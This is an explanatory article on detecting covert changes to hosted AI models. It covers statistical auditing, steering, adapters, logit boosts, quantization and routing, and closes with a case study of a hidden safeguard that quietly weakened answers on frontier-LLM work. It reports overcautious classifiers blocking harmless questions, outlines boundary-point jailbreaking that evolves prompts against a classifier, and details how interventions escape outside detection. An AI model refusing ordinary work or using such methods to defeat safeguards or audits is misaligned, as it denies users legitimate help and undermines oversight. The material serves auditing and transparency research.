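# Detecting Whether a Hosted AI Model Has Been Modified

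## What a hosted model is and what outsiders can observe

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a company's servers. People use it through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The company, or provider, may have trained the model itself or may be running someone else's. Customers send text and get text back, but they do not see the weights (the numbers learned in training that define the model), the instructions the provider adds, or the surrounding software. The provider can change any of these, for everybody or only for certain topics, requests or accounts.

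Many such changes are routine maintenance, but a few are invisible by design. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against work on rival language models. According to the original wording, which Willison (2026) preserved, the safeguard "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic replaced it within days. An outsider trying to detect such a change has only the model's answers and whatever else the provider chooses to expose.

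### From request to answer

The serving stack is everything between a request and its answer. Providers build theirs differently, but in a simplified case, a developer sends the question "Which database suits a small online shop?" and the provider's servers first check whether the account's key is valid and what the customer may use. That check can determine which version of the model replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes one set of weights in two configurations: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small number of vetted partners.

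Next a classifier, often a smaller model, checks the question for topics the provider restricts. Fable 5's newer classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means training another model on this one's outputs. A router uses the result to pick the model and the machines. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the most recent Claude Opus model and the user gets a notice. The API by default blocks the request and returns a reason. Routing also determines where a request runs. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for customers who rent the successor model through Amazon's cloud, lists Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon as possible destinations for a request that enters the US routing profile in Northern Virginia.

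The database question trips no classifier and goes to the model the developer asked for. On the way, the stack usually puts hidden instructions (a system prompt) in front of it and sometimes adds retrieved documents. Software cuts all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass the model works through many layers of intermediate numbers, its activations, and ends with a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. That score is the token's logit. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

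P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the most likely token rises to 87%, and at temperature 0 it is always chosen, which is called greedy decoding. A token's log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of its probability at temperature 1, so the most likely token here has a logprob of about −0.41.

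A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, the stack adds it to the text, and the forward pass runs again for the next token. An output filter may check the text and cut it off or replace it before the developer sees anything.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) concludes that auditors see samples from the whole system, never from the weights alone. It includes a short proof that a provider can adjust a model's logits so that its output probabilities exactly match those of a different model. For a given context, the provider adds to each logit the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it wants and the probability the model gives. This works as long as the original model gives some probability to every token the other model could produce. Text alone therefore cannot show whether the provider swapped the model or adjusted the logits.

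### Who can see what

Outsiders differ a good deal in how far into the stack they can look.

| Access | What it shows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text only | Finished answers, under settings the provider chooses | Ordinary users |
| API text with control of sampling | Answers, with temperature and similar settings in the tester's hands | Developers, academic auditors |
| API with logprobs | The same, plus logprobs for the likeliest tokens | Developers and auditors, on some endpoints |
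| Open weights | A full copy of the model to run and inspect, but not the provider's stack | Anyone with the hardware |
| Inside access | Activations, the weights in service, hidden instructions, logs | The provider; contracted evaluators, in part |

API customers can no longer count on being able to control sampling. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove temperature and logprob settings from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none", an option GPT-6 Astra does not offer. AWS accepts only a temperature of 1.0 for Claude Fable 5.1. Even for models like these, an API has advantages over the app, since a tester can fix the exact input and send it thousands of times. In March 2025, OpenAI still returned logprobs for the top 20 tokens, though Anthropic returned none, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

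Some other providers still return logprobs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to dozens of providers. (An endpoint is a named address at which a provider offers a particular model.) Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned logprobs, usually for between 5 and 20 tokens. Many of these offered open-weight models. An auditor can also download such a model's weights and run a private copy to see how the model should behave, though this doesn't show what a company is serving under that model's name.

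Outsiders can be given different levels of inside access, but the terms for these levels are not standardized. "Black-box" consistently means access to inputs and outputs only, while the meaning of "grey-box" varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a limited view of the model's internals, such as logprobs or some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for a business that runs a service on someone else's model and has the service's logs and system prompts, but cannot see the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Anyone judging an audit should therefore ask what the auditors had access to, because logs and system prompts would reveal a hidden instruction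 that a few activations might not.

Even contracted evaluators often get only black-box access, for a short time and at the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues note that two of them, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators may also be testing something other than the public product. Anthropic gives outside evaluators different iterations of a model, some with its training against harmful answers and some without. This makes sense for measuring dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show what the endpoint serves to a particular customer months later.

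### Three questions that need different tests

"Has the model been modified?" is too vague to test. It can mean at least three things, and for each one the auditor needs to compare the endpoint with a different reference.

An auditor can check whether an endpoint has changed since last month by comparing it with an earlier record of the same endpoint. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the model or to know which model it is, but must have started recording before the change.

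*Is it the model the provider says it is?* To answer this, an auditor needs a trusted copy for comparison. For open weights, that means running the model locally or finding a host the auditor trusts. Cai and colleagues list substitutes a provider might serve, including a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. No outsider has a trusted copy of a closed model, so this question is much harder to answer without the provider's help.

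*Am I being served the same thing as other people?* The reference is a second account, ideally one that sends the same requests at the same time. Different treatment is sometimes official policy. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 again describes one model released in two forms with different safeguards. Checking for an unannounced difference would require the same comparison, but the user would also have to guess which accounts to compare.

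Whether a host serves the model it advertises, whether that model has changed over time, and whether all customers get the same model are separate questions. A host that has served every customer the same quantized model since its first day shows no change from month to month, but it still isn't selling what it advertises. A provider that upgrades a model for everybody has changed the endpoint while still treating all customers alike. A change that affects only one account may not show up in a public monitor that uses another.

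### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Random sampling alone can make an unchanged model answer the same request differently, so an auditor cannot treat a difference between two answers as proof of a change. With the three tokens above, at temperature 1, two draws from the same model disagree about 49% of the time, and an answer contains hundreds of draws.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the responses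 diverged further after that.

This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. With three digits, for instance, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. Because of rounding, the order of the operations in a sum can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A forward pass contains an enormous number of such sums.

Sources disagree about why the order varies from one request to the next. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the variation to graphics chips (GPUs), whose parallel threads may run in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for the ordinary forward pass, and has a good argument: repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits each time. The lab instead attributes the variation to batching.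 Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single customer can see. When the lab switched to software whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. If the lab is right, the noise varies with traffic, and an auditor who compares samples collected at quiet and busy times could mistake that noise for a change in the model.

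Hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. For one small reasoning model at the commonly used 16-bit precision (BF16), accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems, but an auditor tracking a benchmark score could easily mistake a drop of that size for a sign that the model had become worse. At 32-bit precision, the variation nearly disappeared.

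The chosen token can change between runs when the top two candidates are close in probability. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise in the probabilities themselves and found it significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1.

Providers could remove most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes fully repeatable serving with a performance loss of about 34%, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt the batch-independent arithmetic it relies on. However, an outsider cannot assume that a given endpoint uses it. Fixing the random seed is not a substitute, because a seed controls the sampler's draws but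 does not remove the numerical differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Logprobs vary for the same reasons. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and found that each token's logprob fluctuated around its average.

### How a statistical test works

Outsiders therefore need to compare how answers are distributed over many requests. The test starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, so both sets of answers come from the same distribution. It then measures how surprising the data would be if that were true.

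Suppose an auditor asks an endpoint the same yes-or-no question 100 times in October and 100 times in November, and gets 60 yeses and then 42. The auditor can use a permutation test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The auditor pools the 200 answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 100 and records the gap, then repeats this thousands of times. If nothing changed between the months, the month on each answer is an arbitrary label, so the shuffled gaps show what chance alone produces. Fewer than 2% of shuffles give a gap of 18 or more in either direction, and that share is the p-value. Chauvin and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both use permutation tests with more elaborate measures of the gap.

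The auditor has to decide beforehand how small a p-value counts as a change. With the usual threshold of 5%, about one in twenty tests of an unchanged endpoint will falsely report a change. That may be tolerable for a single check, but an hourly monitor with the same threshold would raise more than one false alarm a day on average.

Power is how often the test detects a change that did happen, and it depends on the size of the change. If the true rate of yeses fell from 60% to 42%, a test with 100 requests in each month would detect the change about 70% of the time. If the rate fell only to 55%, the same test would detect it about 10% of the time, and the auditor would need roughly 1,500 requests in each month to raise that to 80%. "No change detected" after 100 requests is therefore weak evidence against a small change, and readers need to know the test's power to interpret such a result.

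## How a provider can change a model for some requests

How large a change an auditor has to detect depends on which requests the provider chooses to change and how it changes them. The trigger is the condition that selects the requests, and the intervention is the change made to them. A provider can pair almost any trigger with almost any intervention, so an auditor who has worked out one still knows little about the other. The trigger determines how much of the intervention's effect shows up in a general test. Suppose an intervention lowers the share of yeses from 60% to 42%, as in the example above, but applies to 2% of requests. The share across all requests then falls by 0.36 percentage points.

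### Triggers

Topic classifiers make mistakes, so an intervention that depends on one will affect some unrelated requests and miss some that the provider meant to change. A provider can target accounts or organisations exactly, because its servers have already checked the account's key. It needs only a list of accounts, which can contain a single customer.

Request metadata is everything that arrives with a request apart from its text, such as the IP address's country, the app version, the language setting and the time. An auditor who tests through the API from a university network probably differs from an ordinary app user on most of these.

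A provider can also change a model according to server load, regardless of who the customer is. *NestedFP* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) proposes running a model at 16-bit precision when traffic is low and at 8-bit precision when it is high. In the day of traffic the paper examined from Microsoft Azure's language-model service, the rate ranged from 0 to 100 requests a second and varied 5.8-fold within one hour. Batch sizes also change with traffic, so an auditor would find it hard to tell such a switch from the ordinary numerical noise that batching may cause.

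Companies also compare versions of a product by giving each version to a random group of users. The software typically uses each account's identifier to compute a fixed, random-looking number from 0 to 99, and gives the new version to accounts numbered below, say, 5. Two colleagues who ask the same question can then get different models for weeks, for reasons unrelated to who they are or what they asked.

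A trigger can also set the strength of an intervention, not just turn it on. Camargo describes a system that would push a message harder at users whose profiles suggest they are receptive, and presents it as technically feasible without claiming that anyone runs one. The trigger can also fire after the answer has begun. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that can start changing a model's activations at a chosen token or position in the text.

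### Prompt modification

The simplest intervention is to change the text the model reads. When a request meets the trigger condition, the serving stack adds a sentence to the system prompt, such as "When several databases would do, recommend MySQL first". It can also rewrite the customer's words or insert a retrieved document. The change takes effect with the next request, and the provider can remove it just as quickly.

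A provider doesn't need a classifier if the instruction itself applies only to certain requests. The sentence about MySQL could be in the system prompt of every request and would still matter only when somebody asked about databases.

In a broad recent comparison, prompting also did the least damage relative to its effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods of making two small Gemma models express a given concept, using another model to score the answers from 0 to 2. On the smaller Gemma, a prompt written by a language model raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered the answers' relevance to the question by 0.11. A basic form of activation steering raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. A more elaborate steering method raised the concept score by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. No activation steering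 method beat the prompt's effect on either model without larger side effects overall.

In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) got much poorer results from prompting. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite texts at one of three reading levels, and a judge model placed only 37% of the rewrites at the requested level, which is close to guessing. However, they used the base version of the model, which has no training in following instructions. Commercial assistants have had that training, so the results from Yang and colleagues are probably a better guide to them.

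Hidden text costs money in proportion to its length, because the model has to process every extra token. If the provider's usage figures include those tokens, the token count reported for an identical request will rise. A long addition can also delay the first token of the answer. Unlike a change to activations or logits, a hidden instruction is text in the model's context, so a user may be able to get the model to repeat it.

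### Activation steering

Activation steering leaves the text alone and changes the model's activations while it works. At a given layer, the activations for one token form a list of numbers, h, often thousands long. The serving software adds a second list of the same length:

h' = h + αv

The steering vector v gives the direction of the behaviour, and α sets how far to push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The remaining layers then process h' as usual.

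To obtain v, the provider runs the model on examples that show the behaviour and on contrasting examples that don't, records the activations at the same layer, and subtracts the second group's average from the first's. For example, suppose activations were only two numbers long. If formal prompts average (3, 1) and casual ones average (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). With α at 0.5, an activation of (2, 4) becomes (3, 4). Collecting the examples takes little work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 50 of each kind per concept.

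How well a steering vector works depends on which activations it is computed from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the text and the token positions they read. Vectors from the last token of a prompt, just before the model starts to answer, produced the target behaviour in readable text 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished answers that displayed the behaviour. Both figures use the best layer and strength the team found. Their explanation is that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do, and text it has already produced is a poor guide to that.

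The steering strength, α, is hard to get right. Fan and colleagues steered three small models towards 150 concepts and sorted 1.4 million answers by whether the concept was missing, present in a sensible answer, or present in an incoherent one. As α rose, fewer answers lacked the concept and more were incoherent. A model pushed too far towards emojis answered a question about machine learning with a string of them. Averaged over all strengths, between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. A provider that tuned α for each concept would do better, because that average includes many strengths nobody would choose. But the range that worked varied between concepts and, to a lesser extent, between prompts, and a provider would normally use one setting for many different requests. Steering also worked less well for surface features, such as capital letters, than for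 habits, such as asking a clarifying question.

A provider can partly predict which vectors will work. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compared the distance between the two averages with the spread of activations within each group. Across six models and 38 datasets, this signal-to-noise ratio correlated with how well steering worked (0.76). They tested only multiple-choice answers, and free text may behave differently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering also works better when the individual pairs of examples point in roughly the same direction as the final vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts an older finding that a vector that works on some inputs may still fail or reverse on others.

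*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as allowing "local and reversible" changes. The changes are reversible, since setting α to 0 stops the intervention at the next token, but later measurements cast doubt on whether they are local. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models and scored the answers on 67 behaviours. They could reliably steer only 47 to 52 of these, depending on the model, and steering one behaviour shifted roughly 22 to 33 others. The typical shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors.

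Those side effects give an auditor something to look for. Ong and colleagues found that about 64% of the variation in the effects they measured followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. An auditor might therefore notice a change in how much the model explains without knowing what the steering is for. A word count alone would not be enough, since length accounted for at most 19% of the links between behaviours. Testing in other languages may also help. Yang and colleagues found that the intended effect of vectors trained on English usually carried over to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, while the side effects grew. For the basic steering method, the loss of fluency roughly doubled.

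The side effects are worse when the trigger selects tokens that don't need steering. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steers a token only when its activations fall below a threshold for honesty. In Llama-3.3-70B, the activations of neutral tokens also fell below the threshold, so the method altered answers that needed no correction. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 16 points. The same method did little damage when it steered for compassion.

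Steering is easy to run on ordinary serving software. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used serving program, that can apply a different vector, set of layers and strength to each request. Estimates of the overhead vary with the software. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) puts the overhead of a fixed vector at close to zero per token. Xu and colleagues steered all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reduced the server's throughput by 6.5% on long answers and 12.3% on short ones. When the server handled one request at a time, generation slowed by 16% to 21%. A customer might notice that slowdown on a quiet connection, but busy servers and network delays can easily hide it.

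### Parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning produces a separate set of weights as large as the original. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small add-on instead. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes a weight matrix W like this:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Their product is the same size as W, so the adapter can change every weight in W, but the matrix of changes has rank at most 8.

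The server can apply the adapter without building W' by calculating Wx as usual for incoming activations x, calculating B(Ax) separately, and adding the two. An adapter therefore shifts activations much as steering does, but its shift depends on the input, while a fixed steering vector adds the same numbers every time. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) develops this connection and notes that steering often needs about a tenth as many parameters as an adapter.

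Because W stays as it is, requests with different adapters, or with none, can share a batch. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports step times for a batch of 256 requests to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each step took 22 milliseconds with 8 different adapters in the batch and 49 milliseconds with 128. Every request in the batch waits for the step to finish, so a customer with no adapter may also get slower answers. Slow answers are therefore poor evidence that a particular account has an adapter.

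A provider can switch adapters quickly and keep a separate one for each customer. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) reports that changing adapters takes less than a millisecond. *Scute* (2026) describes a server that can hold separate adapters for 1,024 customers on one graphics card, using parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) variants of a few megabytes each, though a LoRA adapter of rank 64 took 0.34 gigabytes in the same work. Per-request adapters are already in commercial use for images. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found that about 22% of requests to one service used at least one adapter. Most of the added delay came from loading and merging the first adapter, and the service could hide the loading time by starting to load the adapter early.

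An adapter doesn't need to stay on for the whole answer. In one medical question-answering test, Li and colleagues switched it off after the first generated token. This skipped 92% of the adapter's work during generation and lowered accuracy by only 0.63 percentage points. Switching it off early reduced accuracy more on mathematics and science questions.

A provider can target an adapter at one topic by training it on examples that pair new behaviour on that topic with ordinary behaviour on everything else. How well the change stays on topic depends on those examples. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, LoRA expressed the target concept slightly more strongly than prompting, at 1.08 against 0.96, but lowered relevance nearly three times as much. An adapter adds no hidden instruction for a user to extract and doesn't change the input token count, so an outsider has to look for differences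 in the answers or their logprobs.

### Logit adjustment

A provider can also change the logits just before sampling. In the database question, suppose the only possible next tokens are "PostgreSQL", with a logit of 2, and "MySQL", with a logit of 1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the provider adds 1 to the logit for "MySQL", each token has a probability of 0.5.

Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any unadjusted token by e^δ. A small δ is hard to detect from text alone. For example, adding 0.1 raises MySQL's probability only from 27% to 29%. An auditor would need roughly 7,800 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Logprobs make detection much easier. MySQL's logprob would rise by 0.07, which an auditor might detect in a few requests if the endpoint's logprobs normally vary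 by less than that.

This assumes that the API calculates logprobs after the adjustment. If it calculates them before, the reported logprobs do not change, but they no longer match the text. With the larger shift, for example, the API would still report 27% for MySQL while the name appeared in half of the answers.

Boosting one token may be enough to favour a brand, but changing a style takes a longer list of tokens. An and colleagues built one by counting which tokens are unusually common in one kind of text, such as polite messages, compared with others. At each step, their method takes the model's most likely next tokens, picks those with the highest scores on the list, and adds a constant to their logits. Using only likely tokens helps keep the text grammatical. On the reading-level task, 85% of the texts were at the right level. Results were best at a shift of 1.5 and worsened above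 it. On politeness, accuracy was 77%, compared with 57% for prompting. But perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, rose from 19 to 26, so the polite text was probably less natural.

The extra work is a table lookup and an addition, which is too little for a customer to notice, and the provider can start or stop at any token. The provider can target words precisely, but targeting meaning is harder. For example, a simple boost for the word "MySQL" also applies when the model is listing databases to avoid. Camargo's general formula addresses this by making the size of the shift depend on the context and the user as well as the token, but this requires a more complicated scoring system.

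### Quantization

Quantization rounds weights to a smaller set of possible values so that the model takes up less space. If those values are 0.1 apart, 0.237 becomes 0.2. Practical formats choose the values more carefully, but 4 bits still allow only 16 codes per weight. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) shrank a 27-billion-parameter model from 54 to 17 gigabytes with one 4-bit format.

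The rounding isn't aimed at any particular behaviour. It mostly changes answers the unrounded model gave with low confidence. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two models that pick one option from a fixed list, using the same 2,400 questions each time. An 8-bit format (FP8) changed about 2% of the decisions, and a 4-bit format (NVFP4) changed nearly 6%. Restarting the server, or changing the software, batch size or low-level arithmetic routine, never changed more than 0.92% of decisions.

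Average scores can hide most of this. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model got only six fewer right than the original, but 436 of its decisions got worse and were almost cancelled out by improvements elsewhere. *K2-Horizon* (2026) likewise reports small average losses from NVFP4 of 0.6 points for a 375-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. An auditor who compares individual answers will therefore find many more changes than one who compares benchmark totals.

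Quantization normally means loading a different copy of the weights, but several research systems avoid this. Lee and colleagues split each 16-bit weight into two 8-bit parts. The server uses both parts when traffic is light and only the upper part when it is heavy, which raises throughput by up to 55%. In a one-minute test with realistic traffic, the 16-bit model missed its speed target for 19 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for the switching system, which ran at full precision more than two thirds of the time. *NestMSQ* (2026) describes a system that can change precision within a single answer, and *MorphServe* (2025) describes one that swaps individual layers as traffic changes. These systems show that load-dependent precision is practical, but they don't show that commercial providers use it.

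This kind of switch affects all requests the server is handling at the time. To use lower precision only for certain accounts, a provider would more likely keep a quantized copy of the model on separate machines and send those accounts' requests there.

### Routing to another model

Routing a request to a different model changes everything at once, including knowledge, style and mistakes. Doing this without disclosing it is substitution. *RouterWise* (2026) describes two common designs. A cascade sends each prompt to the cheapest model first, then to a more expensive one if a quality score is too low. Other routers choose a model before any model starts to answer.

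Choosing a model for each request takes time, but not always enough to notice. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) reports a median of 2.2 milliseconds for a router that looks for patterns in the text and 19.5 milliseconds for one that uses a small language model. Normal variation in network delay would usually hide both. The router in *Brick* (2026) was far slower, with a median of 494 milliseconds over 6,376 live requests and more than 2.5 seconds for the slowest 5%. The speed of the chosen model can affect response time even more. In a benchmark, *Brick*'s router cut the median time for a complete answer from 51.2 to 22.8 seconds compared with sending everything to one large model.

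A router can send one request to the original model and the next to a substitute, as long as the substitute is already loaded. The substitute generates the whole answer, so the change is only as precise as the rule that selects which requests to reroute. Models from different families usually split text into tokens differently, so the input token count for an identical prompt may change. A smaller model from the same family often splits text the same way, and in that case the count would not change.

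The table below covers the case where the provider does nothing to hide the change. Since the provider controls the timing and reports the token counts, it could delay answers or leave hidden tokens out of the total.

| | Prompt modification | Activation steering | PEFT | Logit adjustment | Quantization | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switching** | Next request | Next token | Next request, or during an answer | Next token | During an answer in some research systems; otherwise needs a second copy | Next request |
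| **Cost to run** | Grows with the added text | Low | Low with few adapters, higher with many | Very low | Saves money | Depends on the model chosen |
| **Aim** | Topics and situations described in words | Broad behaviours, unevenly | Whatever the training examples cover | Particular words | No particular behaviour | Whole requests |
| **Side effects** | Usually small | Often wide | Depend on training | Unnatural text if the shift is large | Small and scattered | Every difference between the models |
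| **Text** | Model may repeat the instruction | Different tone or level of detail | Different style or content | Some words appear too often | A few different answers | Different knowledge and style |
| **Logprobs** | Shift most on related topics | Shift on many tokens | Shift on many tokens | Shift on chosen tokens, or disagree with the text | Small shifts throughout | Differ throughout |
| **Speed** | Later first token if the addition is long | Slightly slower | Slower when a batch has many adapters | No visible change | Often faster | Router's delay, then the other model's speed |
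| **Token counts** | Higher input count if hidden tokens are included | Longer or shorter answers | Longer or shorter answers | Little change | Little change | Different input count if the models split text differently |

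## Known cases and how they came to light

Most known changes to hosted models were discovered when people noticed something odd in the answers. Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed the Claude Fable 5 safeguard in writing on the day of release and said that users would not be able to see it working.

### The Claude Fable 5 safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The launch announcement listed three areas in which a classifier would pass requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened. The announcement left out a fourth area, the development of frontier large language models (LLMs). As *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points out, Anthropic mentioned this area only in section 1.5 of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities, tests and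 safeguards.

Requests in this fourth area included help with pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would make its answers less useful for this work. In the original card, the company gave prompt changes, steering vectors and PEFT as examples of how it would do this, but did not say which it used. At launch, before the public had used the model, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and expected hardly any other change in behaviour.

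A tester who drew 1,000 requests at random from all of Fable 5's traffic would have had a 26% chance of including at least one affected request. The affected share could have been large among the targeted organisations' requests. If these organisations accounted for all the affected requests and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, since organisations that build language models are likely to send more than average.

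A few people read the 319-page document on release day. In a link post dated 10 June, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage (Willison, 2026). The backlash from researchers, developers and policy experts began within hours of the release, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

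Anthropic changed the policy within about two days. It apologised and told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The restriction remained, but flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as those about cybersecurity and biology already did. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but said that dropping the whole category would have been better.

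Anthropic replaced the original text in section 1.5 of the system card with the new policy on 11 June. A changelog records the replacement but does not quote the old wording. The central passage survives because critics copied it. Willison, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* all reproduce it, and their copies agree. An auditor who relies on a provider's documentation should keep dated copies of it.

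The revised card's section on model welfare still describes the original safeguard, which Anthropic writes "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. The safeguard that Anthropic launched did not raise measured distress above the unmodified model's level. This passage is the best available evidence that the company built and ran such interventions, rather than only reserving the right to. It also suggests that a badly tuned intervention can leave signs in a model's reasoning, though a well-tuned one may not.

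### The case for silence and the case against

Anthropic restricted this kind of work because it was worried about speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards, and because its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later said its main targets were foreign adversaries, whom terms of service and account bans barely affect.

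Anthropic hid the restriction because a visible safeguard gives attackers a signal. If a request triggers a notice, an attacker can reword it until the notice disappears. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that evolves prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. A slightly worse answer gives such a method much less information. To withstand probing, a visible classifier has to cover a wide margin around the forbidden topic, so it also catches harmless requests. In the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard could be aimed more narrowly, and that this let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

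There is some truth to this. Goldman reports that when Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned users that they might see more false positives. The filters that had been visible from the start were already catching harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker model. Mowshowitz estimates that the visible safeguards together are triggered by about 5% of ordinary queries. That is far above 0.03%, though most of the difference may come from cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic was most anxious not to miss anything.

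However, if silence makes a safeguard harder to defeat, it should be even more useful against cyberattacks, which seem more urgent to prevent. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this puzzle but does not resolve it. Anthropic's emphasis on speed may be part of the answer, since it suggests that a robust visible classifier for LLM development was not ready in time.

The critics' most practical objection was that users could not report when a hidden safeguard was triggered by mistake. Earlier Claude classifiers had also blocked harmless requests, but users saw the refusals and complained, and Anthropic used the complaints to make the classifiers more precise. When a hidden safeguard is triggered, the user sees only a poor answer and cannot tell what caused it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that the provider could widen the safeguard's scope unnoticed,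 because users could not tell a broader restriction from a general decline in quality.

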